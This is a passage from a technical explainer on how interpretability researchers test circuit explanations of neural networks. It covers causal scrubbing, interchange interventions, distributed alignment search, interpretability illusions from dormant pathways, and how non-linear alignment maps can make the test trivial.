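| Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads approximated | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Unusual tokens treated separately | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

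Each of the first three columns shows the score when the researchers scrubbed only the paths into that column's vector. The simple account did worst on the query, so the induction heads use much more than the current token's embedding to decide where to look. The overall score of 35% did not surprise the researchers or some of the people who first described induction heads, whose guesses were roughly right.

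### What the extra paths concede

First-layer heads often attend to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. The first revision lets the induction heads use this change. For the query and value, every first-layer head may now pass on what it reads from the current token, and for the key, what it reads from the previous token. How strongly it attends to that token still comes from the other text. This revision raised the score to 62%. In the revised hypothesis, the induction heads work with tokens that the whole first layer has already processed, instead of with raw embeddings and a single previous-token head.

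The next revision let the query and key depend on the last three tokens instead of one, which raised the score to 76%. Under this hypothesis, an earlier "N" is a better match if its surroundings are similar, and the tokens around it may also affect whether the network should copy what follows. The researchers tried other combinations of positions, and the last three for both vectors was the smallest combination that captured nearly all of the effect.

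Leaving four first-layer heads alone when computing the query and key raised the result to 91%. These were the previous-token head and three heads (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5) that attend to copies of the current token anywhere in the text. This is a large concession, because anything these heads do now counts as part of the explanation, whether or not anyone understands it.

The researchers therefore looked for a more specific description. Heads in the first layer read only token embeddings, so attending to four copies of "Democratic" gives the same output as attending to one. For the query, the researchers split the output of each of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, plus an error term. They took the error term from the other text and returned the key to its previous version. The score fell only to 86%, according to Redwood's summary of the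 experiment. One sentence can therefore describe most of what the simple account had missed about the query, though the query now depends on several heads instead of just the embedding.

A final revision addressed cases where the previous-token head does not attend to the previous token. For example, at "ve" in "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical, using a short list of quote marks and common words, and allowed swaps of the head's attention only within each group. This raised the total to 89%, even though they considered the sorting rule "clearly somewhat wrong" and the revision did not correctly describe what the head does at atypical positions.

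### The circuit for names

Alexandre Variengien, who helped discover GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences about Mary and John, later applied causal scrubbing to it while working at Redwood. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as 26 attention heads in seven classes. Variengien fed the original sentence to the circuit's paths and a sentence with the same wording but random names to all other paths. He then measured how much of the logit difference (the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names) remained, using 100 samples.

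In his first test, paths through the circuit could also pass through any MLP, because the original work had not studied the MLPs. The scrubbed network kept 50% of the logit difference. His second test kept only direct connections between heads in the circuit and any path from the embeddings to certain inputs of those heads, and the scrubbed network kept 22%. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points, but with 100 samples, each average has a standard error of only about six points.

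The original ablation test had given the same circuit 87%. Variengien gave two reasons for the difference. Resampling does more damage here than replacing activations with their mean, and causal scrubbing selects paths, whereas the earlier test selected nodes. For example, the circuit contains induction heads that act at the repeated name and name mover heads that copy the answer at the end of the sentence. In the ablation test, the name movers receive the induction heads' correct output because both are in the circuit. But the circuit has no direct connection between them, so under causal scrubbing the name movers receive the induction heads' output from the other sentence.

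This is probably the clearest example from a trained network of what path-level claims add. The listed heads can be sufficient even when the account of how they connect is badly incomplete. Variengien still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but concluded that many more paths matter and that nobody could describe them briefly. The scores lowered his opinion of the explanation but did not make him seriously doubt the original claims.

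### How good is 50%?

Shlegeris's doubts about what "loss explained" means were about scores like these. In his comment on Redwood's main post, he described the results for induction and the parenthesis checker as "numbers like 20% and 50%". Those numbers don't match the published scores for either experiment. They are close to Variengien's 22% and 50% for the name circuit, so he may have been thinking of that experiment instead.

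He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. With scores this low, he thought one had to treat the explanations as partially correct and work out how to measure partial correctness and how much is enough. He thought they might already be good enough for use in AI alignment, or might be "so wrong as to be basically useless". He had thought the explanations seriously incomplete when he first saw the results, but was less sure by the time he wrote the comment.

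Shlegeris later became more pessimistic about interpretability, though not about the method. In a retrospective review, he called the metric the most reasonable one available and said the main contribution of causal scrubbing was its negative results. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size, and that the results had rightly helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability.

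Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, liked the method but worried that it "sets the bar too high" for what counts as a real circuit. The name circuit gives his worry some support, because it had the kind of practical use by which Shlegeris wanted to judge explanations. The circuit picks out the name that appears only once, so its discoverers tried repeating the right name in an extra sentence. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small* reports that the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Researchers can evidently use an explanation that scores 50% to predict a failure. But the discoverers also said that they could have found these examples without the circuit through more trial and error, so the case doesn't show that a partial explanation would be enough when failures are harder to guess.

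A low score counts against the claim that the listed paths are the whole mechanism, which is what causal scrubbing tests, but Nanda is right that it doesn't make a circuit worthless. The percentages are hard to compare across experiments because 0% stands for the result with shuffled labels in the parenthesis checker, the result with ablated induction heads in the language model, and no remaining logit difference in the task with names. It is safer to compare two hypotheses about the same behaviour on the same data, though the extra splits in the parenthesis checker show that a higher score can still be misleading.

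### Later uses

In his retrospective review, Shlegeris also wrote that causal scrubbing had attracted little follow-up work, partly because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to get it working. Lawrence Chan, who was first author on the early write-up, agreed that the low scores had held back adoption but replied that the method had found some uses. He had used his own implementation to check published explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic (addition in which the numbers wrap around, as on a clock). He said these explanations held up "quite well" but gave no figures. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles by Stephen Casper. Chan acknowledged that these successes were all on toy or tiny models.

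A more limited version appears in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which studies a network trained to reach cheese in a maze. The hypothesis is that 11 channels at one point in the network depend only on where the cheese is. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with activations from another maze, which either had the cheese in the same place or was chosen without that restriction. If the first kind of swap changed the network's choices less, they would count that as evidence for the hypothesis. This requirement is weaker than preserving the behaviour, because channels that also track several other things could meet it.

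*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check whether a circuit causes a behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) takes causal scrubbing as its model for validating circuits but does not apply it in full. Its circuits come from transformers trained to have few nonzero weights, which should make them easier to explain, but they are still not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards. In early tests, even resampling only the parts outside the circuit was a much harder test than mean ablation. The researchers used mean ablation instead, arguing that the loss in faithfulness was not so bad, and left full causal scrubbing as a goal for future work.

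*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests the name circuit with an interchange intervention. The circuit's subject-inhibition heads are supposed to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The researchers swapped the information these heads should carry between pairs of sentences and checked whether the answer flipped as predicted. It flipped in 64.5% of pairs in the unmodified GPT-2, and in 93% after further training designed to concentrate the behaviour in a smaller circuit. None of the flips predicted from a deliberately false hypothesis occurred. The 64.5% is not comparable with Variengien's 50%, because it measures how often swapping one variable changes the answer as predicted. His figure measures how much of the behaviour survives when every path outside the circuit carries information from another sentence.

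## How node-based interchange interventions work

Interchange interventions, such as the one on the name circuit, make the same swap in the network and in the interpretation. They come from the theory of causal abstraction, which treats the network and the interpretation as causal graphs. Each node is a variable, and an intervention fixes some variables at chosen values. The interpretation is a faithful simplification of the network if matching interventions always have matching effects.

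### Translating between the two graphs

Geiger and colleagues use an alignment to define what counts as matching. It assigns each variable of the interpretation a set of network nodes, with no node in more than one set. Nodes outside every set are left out of the comparison. Unlike Redwood's correspondence, the alignment also gives each variable a function, τ, that maps the activations of its nodes to a value of the variable.

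A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, square or pentagon, and the answer is True if the shapes within each pair (the first two and the last two) are equal in both pairs or in neither. In the interpretation, Y₁ is whether the first two shapes are equal, Y₂ is whether the last two are, and the output Z is whether Y₁ equals Y₂.

Suppose a small network represents a triangle as 0, a square as 1 and a pentagon as 2. Node D₁ computes the distance between the first two numbers, and D₂ the distance between the last two. The network outputs True if both distances are 0 or both are above 0. The alignment matches Y₁ to D₁ and Y₂ to D₂, and τ translates a distance of 0 as True and a distance of 1 or 2 as False. τ doesn't translate a distance of 7, because no input produces it.

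Write G[i](x) for the values of all the network's nodes when it runs on input x under intervention i, and use the same notation for the interpretation I. The causal-abstraction condition is then:

τ(G[i](x)) = I[τ(i)](τ(x))

The experimenter intervenes in the network and translates the result. This must match the result of translating the input and the intervention first, then running the interpretation on them. The results must match for every input and every intervention that has a translation.

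For example, let x be (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and let i set D₁ to 1. D₂ is also 1, so the network outputs True. These values translate to Y₁ = False, Y₂ = False and Z = True. If we translate i first, it becomes "set Y₁ to False", and the interpretation also computes Y₂ = False and Z = True, so the condition holds in this case.

### Using one source input for both graphs

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which activations stand for True. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by taking the replacement values from runs of both graphs on a source input that the experimenter picks. D₁'s activation on the source input replaces its activation in the network's base run, and Y₁'s value on the same input replaces its value in the interpretation's base run. The two replacements correspond because they come from the same input, so the experimenter doesn't have to write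 down τ.

| | Base | Source | Base with the first equality variable from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | triangle, triangle, triangle, square | square, triangle, triangle, triangle | as for the base |
| D₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network's output | False | False | True |
| Y₁ | True | False | False |
| Y₂ | False | True | False |
| Interpretation's output | False | False | True |

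The base and the source both give False on their own, but the swap gives True in both graphs.

The shared inputs define τ implicitly, because an activation translates to the value the interpretation has on an input that produces it. This only works if the interpretation has the same value on every input that produces that activation. If D₁ held the sum of the first two codes instead of their distance, it would be 2 for (square, square), where Y₁ is True, and also for (triangle, pentagon), where Y₁ is False. Geiger and colleagues point out that the causal abstraction relation doesn't hold for such an alignment.

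### Predicting a change

Causal scrubbing would not allow the swap in the table, because Y₁ has different values on the base (True) and the source (False). An interchange intervention allows it, so the interpretation can predict a specific new answer, which the network may not output.

Suppose a researcher mistakenly matches Y₁ to a node that the rest of the network never reads. Swapping this node's activation never changes the output. If the experimenter swapped it only between inputs with the same value of Y₁, the output would stay the same, just as the interpretation predicts, and the mistake would go unnoticed. With the inputs in the table, the network keeps answering False when it should switch to True. (Causal scrubbing would catch this mistake in a different way, by resampling the real D₁, which the hypothesis treats as unimportant.)

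Tasks with more possible answers allow more specific predictions. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, hypothesized to add the first two and then the third. The total is 9 for (1, 3, 5) and 15 for (4, 5, 6). Replacing the first input's partial sum, 4, with the second input's, 9, should produce an output of 9 + 5 = 14. Neither input has that total, so a network with a different mechanism is unlikely to produce it by accident.

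### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the interpretation give the same output. If every base input serves as its own source, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is how often the two agree on ordinary inputs.

What counts as a good IIA depends on the task and on how the experimenter picks the inputs. In the shapes task, the first two shapes are equal on a third of all inputs, so a random base and a random source disagree about Y₁ in 4/9 of cases. The output should flip only in those cases. Intervening on the node that nothing reads never changes the output, so the result would still be correct in the other 5/9, for an IIA of 56%. If the experimenter picked only pairs for which the output should flip, the IIA would be 0%.

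IIA compares only the outputs, although the condition covers every node that has a counterpart. This is because researchers already know how to translate the output (the network answers True whenever the logit for True is larger), but would need an explicit τ to compare the nodes in between. A swap can also give a later node an activation that no ordinary input produces, and the shared inputs don't show how to translate it. Comparing only outputs can miss disagreements at the nodes in between.

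### Several sources at once

Swapping one variable always combines the source's value for that variable with the base's values for the others. To test other combinations, the experimenter can take each variable's value from a different source, as long as the variables' sets of nodes do not overlap.

For instance, we can keep (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) as the base and take the first equality variable from (pentagon, square, square, square), where D₁ is 1, and the second from (square, square, triangle, pentagon), where D₂ is 2. Each of these three inputs gives False on its own. After the intervention, both distances are above 0, so the network outputs True. The interpretation also gives True, because Y₁ and Y₂ are both False.

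Geiger and colleagues built a larger network by hand for this task, with four neurons assigned to each equality variable. There are 81 possible inputs, so each variable has 81², or 6,561, combinations of a base and a source. Swapping both variables from separate sources gives 81³, or 531,441, combinations. They used code to confirm that the network and the interpretation agree on all of them. For a language model, the experimenter can only test a sample of the combinations. Swapping one variable at a time needs far fewer runs but can miss errors in how the variables combine.

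### Every later reader gets the new value

When several later nodes read the swapped node, they all receive the new value. In the earlier four-node graph, for example, a swap at Q changes what both R and S read. Swaps in the interpretation work the same way, so the test treats the node as holding a single quantity that all of those later nodes use.

In a transformer, swapping the residual stream at one position changes what every later layer reads from that position. It doesn't change information that earlier attention heads copied from there to other positions. The result therefore depends on the layer and position of the swap.

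### Variables that don't match whole neurons

So far, each variable has had its own neurons, but a network may spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem using a network with two hidden neurons. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20° to produce the hidden neurons' values, H₁ and H₂, and the network answers True if H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is above 0.

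| Input | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The interpretation has one variable for each input and takes their AND. A natural alignment matches the first variable to H₁ and the second to H₂. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the first variable's value with its source value should change the output to True. But when H₁ is replaced with its source value, the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs False.

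This is the only one of the 16 pairs of base and source that fails for H₁, so the IIA is 94%, although the network answers every ordinary input correctly. Always answering False would score 75%. The error is in the alignment, not the interpretation. If the experimenter rotates (H₁, H₂) back by 20°, the two coordinates equal the first and second inputs, respectively. Swapping in coordinates from the source there and rotating the result forward again gives the predicted answer for all 16 pairs of base and source.

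This is a distributed interchange intervention. It replaces the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace and keeps the rest:

h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

The columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. In the example, R is the single column (0.94, 0.34). The base activation, (−0.34, 0.94), has a component of 0 in this direction, and the source activation, (0.60, 1.28), has a component of 1. The formula therefore adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base activation, giving (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs True.

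### Learning the rotation

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network beforehand. Trying every alignment with whole neurons is also impractical, because even a layer of 100 neurons has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to assign each neuron to one of two variables or to neither. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in the 2023 paper, learns the rotation by gradient descent. The researcher makes many swaps, uses the interpretation to work out the correct output for each, and adjusts R until the network's outputs match. As *Addressing divergent representations* explains, the network's own weights stay frozen, and the researcher then measures IIA on new swaps.

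*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also treats the rotation as one case of an alignment function, which can be any learnable invertible transformation.

In the standard version, the researcher must choose the subspace's number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of each subspace along with the rotation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula for using several sources. Each variable has its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and the intervention replaces the part of the activation in that subspace with the same part from the variable's own source. One remaining subspace keeps the base's values.

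In the 2023 paper, DAS reached an IIA of 100% on a network trained on the hierarchical equality task. The subspaces it found represented the two equality relations and couldn't be broken down into representations of the individual objects. DAS also reached 100% on a fine-tuned language model, for a variable representing whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But that subspace contained separate representations of the two words, so perfect IIA did not mean that the model had already computed the relation at that point in the network.

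DAS still compares only outputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that DAS mostly ignores how τ is constructed, and that researchers then take a well-fitting alignment as enough evidence for the interpretation.

### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to find out how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Their interpretation has variables for the input month, the offset (here, six) and the output month. They trained a separate alignment for each variable after every attention and MLP sublayer, at the last token of the prompt. They did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

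In one swap, the base question is which month comes two months after April, and the source question is which month comes six months after October. Without the swap, the model's answers are June and April, respectively. If a subspace holds the input month, replacing its contents in the base run with those from the source run should make the model answer December, which is two months after October.

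Just before the MLP in layer 18, the IIA was above 95% for both the input month and the offset. Immediately after that MLP, it was about 80 points lower for the input month and reached 100% for the output month. The results for weekdays and hours were similar. This is good evidence that the model combines the month and the offset in layer 18. Later layers can then use the combined result, so changing the input month alone no longer reliably changes the answer. The figures are for the best subspace size the researchers tried, eight dimensions for months.

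An IIA of 100% for the output month doesn't show what the subspace contains. When the question is which month comes six months after August, the subspace could contain either February or 14, the sum of six and August's place in the calendar, which later layers then convert to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving the contents of the subspace into plain addition prompts, using the subspaces for both tasks together. If the model had stored the sum, the contents moved from the August question should make it answer 14, whatever numbers the addition prompt contained.

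The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15, which both lead to March, produced different numbers. The model therefore keeps the sum at this point, and τ maps both 3 and 15 to March. The output month describes the subspace correctly, but less precisely than the sum does. The researchers found the difference only because they moved the activation to a task where 3 and 15 have different answers.

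### When the search finds nothing

IIA can be low even when the rotation is learned. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic problems. The researchers paired problems so that exchanging the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, and they counted a swap as successful only if the model gave the exact answer predicted. On new problems, the IIA was 1.6% for one version of the model and 12.5% for another.

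The scores were also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, on the problems used to choose the alignment, so the search mainly failed to find a good alignment, rather than finding one that didn't generalize to new problems. This counts against the claim that a linear subspace at the places searched holds the carry. The models could still track the carry elsewhere or in a form that no rotation can isolate, just as the AND network held both of its variables even though neither had its own neuron.

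## How interchange interventions can accept a wrong alignment

A wrong alignment can still have a high IIA, because the test compares only outputs, some versions swap only one variable at a time, and a learned alignment can produce the predicted outputs in a way that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. A low IIA can also mislead, because the search may have missed a good alignment, as it may have done with the carry.

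### Variables that the output never reads

In the shapes task, Y₁ is whether the first two shapes are equal, Y₂ is whether the last two are, and the network's nodes D₁ and D₂ hold the corresponding distances. Suppose a researcher adds a variable T, "the first shape is a triangle", which nothing else in the interpretation uses, and matches it to a spare neuron that always outputs 0 and that nothing else in the network reads. Swapping T changes neither the interpretation's output nor the network's, so every swap gives the predicted result and the IIA is 100%. But the neuron can't represent T, because τ would have to map 0 to both True and False.

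A researcher can also invent a connection between variables that do exist. Suppose the interpretation computes W, "the first two shapes differ", from Y₁, and again leaves W unused. The network has a neuron that computes the same thing directly from the shapes, without reading D₁. On ordinary inputs the neuron always matches W. When the experimenter swaps in different values for Y₁ and D₁, however, W changes but the neuron keeps its value. The causal-abstraction condition fails, yet the outputs still agree. In the extreme case, a network that always gives the same answer would fit any interpretation that always gives that answer, whatever its internal structure.

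Deleting every variable that has no effect on the interpretation's output would remove T and W. A preference for simple interpretations might not remove every invented part, because a variable could affect the output only on rare combinations of inputs that a sample of swaps never includes.

Geiger and colleagues proved in 2021 that an IIA of 100% does imply a valid abstraction, but only for an interpretation with a single variable between its input and its output. The researcher has to fold any other variables into the remaining functions. For the shapes task, the interpretation would compute Y₁ and then compute the answer directly from Y₁ and the last two shapes, without a separate Y₂. After a swap at Y₁, only the output can change, so comparing outputs checks everything the swap could affect.

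If the score is 100% over all pairs of base and source inputs, not just a sample, then inputs with different values of Y₁ must also have different activations. Suppose two inputs had the same activation but different values of Y₁. For any base input, the network would give the same answer whichever of the two supplied the swap. The interpretation would give different answers for some base input, so at least one swap would fail. This argument only works for a variable whose values affect the output, and T's values do not.

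A researcher can run this test separately for Y₁ and Y₂. Passing both tests doesn't show that the interpretation with both variables is right, because swapping one variable at a time doesn't test how they combine.

### Single swaps and a majority vote

A small example makes the gap between single and simultaneous swaps concrete. A network has five identical nodes, each of which checks whether a number x is between 5 and 10. It outputs True if at least three of the five are True. A researcher proposes a different account of four of the nodes and of the final vote:

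| Part | What the network computes | What the interpretation claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes 1 and 2 | is x between 5 and 10? | is x at least 5? |
| Nodes 3 and 4 | is x between 5 and 10? | is x at most 10? |
| Node 5 | is x between 5 and 10? | is x between 5 and 10? |
| Output | at least three are True | at least four are True |

The two always agree on ordinary inputs. If x is between 5 and 10, all five nodes of the interpretation are True. If x is outside that range, only two are True, which is too few.

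The interpretation and the network also agree after any single swap. When the base is in the range, one swap leaves at least four True nodes in both graphs, so both output True. When the base is outside the range, one swap can raise the number of True nodes from two to at most three in the interpretation, and from zero to at most one in the network, so both output False. The IIA for single swaps is therefore 100%, whichever inputs the experimenter uses.

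Swapping two nodes at once is enough to expose the error. When the base input is 7 and nodes 1 and 2 take their values from the source input 1, three nodes are still True in both the network and the interpretation. The network therefore outputs True, but the interpretation requires four True nodes, so it outputs False. If the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, and nodes 1 and 2 each get their own random source, the two graphs agree in 22 of the 27 combinations, which gives an IIA of 81%.

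Causal scrubbing also detects the error on these three inputs. The network's average output, counting True as 1, is 1/3, because only 7 is in the range. With 1 or 18 as the base, the permitted swaps leave at least three nodes False, so the output stays at 0. With 7 as the base, nodes 1 and 2 may take their values from 7 or 18, since both are at least 5, and nodes 3 and 4 may take theirs from 7 or 1. Each of these four nodes is True half the time, while node 5 is always True. The output is True if at least two of the four are True, which happens with probability 11/16. The scrubbed average is therefore 1/3 × 11/16 = 11/48, or about 0.23.

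Early versions of interchange interventions allowed only one variable to change at a time and would have accepted this interpretation. Later versions allow simultaneous swaps from several sources, so the weakness remains only when an experimenter does not use them.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Learned subspaces bring a different risk. Swapping one direction of an activation and keeping the rest can create a combination that the network never produces by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a swap can change the output exactly as predicted without changing the variable that the network uses.

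The toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The first and third hold x, and the second is always 0. The output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The network passes x through h₃. h₁ is disconnected because its weight in the output is 0, and h₂ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but never varies on ordinary inputs.

The experimenter now swaps values from the source input 5 into a run on the base input 1. One swap replaces h₃. The other replaces the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is the unit vector (1, 1, 0)/√2.

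| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with h₃ from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the halfway direction from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps give the predicted output, 5, as they do for every other pair of inputs, so both alignments have perfect IIA. In the last row, though, h₃ still holds the base input. The two inputs produce different values of h₁, which has no effect on the output, and the swap moves half of that difference into h₂, which does affect it. The direction therefore correlates with x because of h₁ but changes the output through h₂.

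This can happen in the hidden layer of a transformer's MLP. In GPT-2 small, that layer has 3,072 dimensions, which the MLP's last matrix maps to 768, so changes within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the name task, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the two names. The subject-inhibition heads pass information about this order to the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, which lies between them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) still found a direction in that MLP along which swapping activations pushed the model towards the wrong name, as swapping the name order should. Makelov and colleagues compared this direction with one that DAS found in the residual stream after the same layer. The reduction in the table is the average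 share of the logit difference that a swap removes, so a value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name after the swap.

| What the experimenter swaps | Reduction | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
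| The same, without the part that the name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the MLP carried the name order, swapping its whole activation would transfer the order too, but the swap made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the part of the direction that nothing downstream uses also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks and was similar to the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other (a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions). Makelov and colleagues think residual-stream directions are safer in general, because every earlier component at that position must add its output to the residual stream, so none can bypass the swap.

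DAS also found a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DAS had discovered something the MLP learned.

Makelov and colleagues found a more pronounced version of the problem when they changed facts that GPT-2 XL recalls, such as making it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Swapping single directions in MLP layers often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and swapping whole MLP activations did almost nothing. They suggest that this explains why researchers had been able to edit a fact by changing the weights of layers that did not appear to store it. They show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to intervening on a single direction, so it too can work by activating a dormant pathway.

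### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these effects occur but reject the word "illusion". On an ordinary input, an activation usually has some component in directions that later layers ignore. A correct subspace may therefore also have such a component, and they see no reason to rule it out for that.

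Their main example is the toy network's h₃, which everyone agrees is the right unit. The output depends on the hidden units only through 2h₂ + h₃, so the direction of h₃ also has a disconnected part. Removing this part from the vector (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using that shorter vector for the swap from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this calculation, h₃ loses 80% of its effect and would count as an illusion.

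The result depends on whether the remaining part is scaled back to length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe their check as a swap along the subspace that this part spans, which requires the scaling. The output is then 5, and h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that scaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example scaling removes it. Their broader complaint still holds, because the halfway direction also passes the scaled check. The network has a single output, so only one direction of the hidden layer affects it, and removing the disconnected part turns every candidate into that direction. The check is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, where 768 dimensions can matter.

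Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction between the right direction and the illusory one is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer can give the halfway direction the role of h₃. The distinction has a firmer basis in GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix activations from two separate components, an MLP and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also point out that a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers is a failed alignment by the usual standard. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and an earlier study of the language model Alpaca found IIAs of about 85%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components often share one signal, and three with an effect of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues are right that nobody relying on IIA would have accepted the MLP direction for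 the name task. The experiments on facts are better evidence that a wrong alignment can pass, because those swaps changed the model's answers.

The disagreement is partly about what an alignment should establish. A direction that reliably changes the answer can be used to control the model, whichever pathway it uses. But the network may not store the variable in that direction on ordinary inputs, and most readers would take the alignment to mean that it does. Geiger has co-authored work on both sides of the argument, including the conference version of Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

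### When the map does the computing

DAS restricts the alignment to a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that without some restriction, and under five assumptions, one can align any network perfectly with any algorithm for the task the network solves, which makes the test trivial.

The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must give each input its own activation, so no information about the input is lost. For each possible output, every layer must also have some activation that produces it. The network needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, and it must solve the task.

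In rough outline, the argument for the shapes task starts from the fact that each input has its own activation. An invertible map can therefore give each activation a label with three parts: the value of Y₁, the value of Y₂, and the exact input. The base (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) gets the label "True, False" followed by those four shapes. If the source has Y₁ = False, the swap changes the label to "False, False" followed by the same shapes. No input has this label, because the first two shapes are equal. The inverse map can therefore turn it into any unused activation for which the network outputs True, as the interpretation predicts. The network may never have computed whether two shapes are equal, since the map can do all of that computation.

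The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one. They compared three kinds of map: one that works with whole neurons, the linear kind that DAS uses, and a non-linear kind that uses an invertible neural network. On a version of the shapes task with vectors instead of shapes, the linear map's IIA fell substantially in the third layer of a small trained network. This would normally suggest that the equality variables sit in the earlier layers. But the non-linear map's IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. This kind of map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

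They then turned to the name task and several Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their interpretation has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size they tried, although those models cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes a network that solves the task. For the largest model, which starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map scored close to 100% throughout training. The linear map came close to that score only once the model was fully trained.

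Even a powerful map can fail in practice. All three kinds of map stayed at around 50% for an interpretation that stores the identity of the first vector, apparently because the non-linear map was still too small.

One reply is to keep allowing only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. That is reasonable if networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), by Geiger, Harding and Icard, reports that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations, and a linear search would miss them. Neuroscientists often use linear maps to compare brains with models, and some think that allowing any linear map is already too permissive. The Pythia results give this worry some support.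 The linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

Another reply is to test whether an alignment generalises. The proof amounts to an extreme form of overfitting, since the map can treat every input separately. When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. This check is useful, but the new data must differ in the right way, because the same maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names. This check also doesn't detect dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and it still had its effect.

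Both sets of experiments suggest repeating the search on a network with random weights as an easy control. If the IIA is about as high there, the trained network's IIA is not evidence of anything the network learned.

### Activations the network never produces

Swapping along the halfway direction in the toy network sets h₂ to 2, although h₂ is 0 on every input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that swaps very often create unnatural activations like this.

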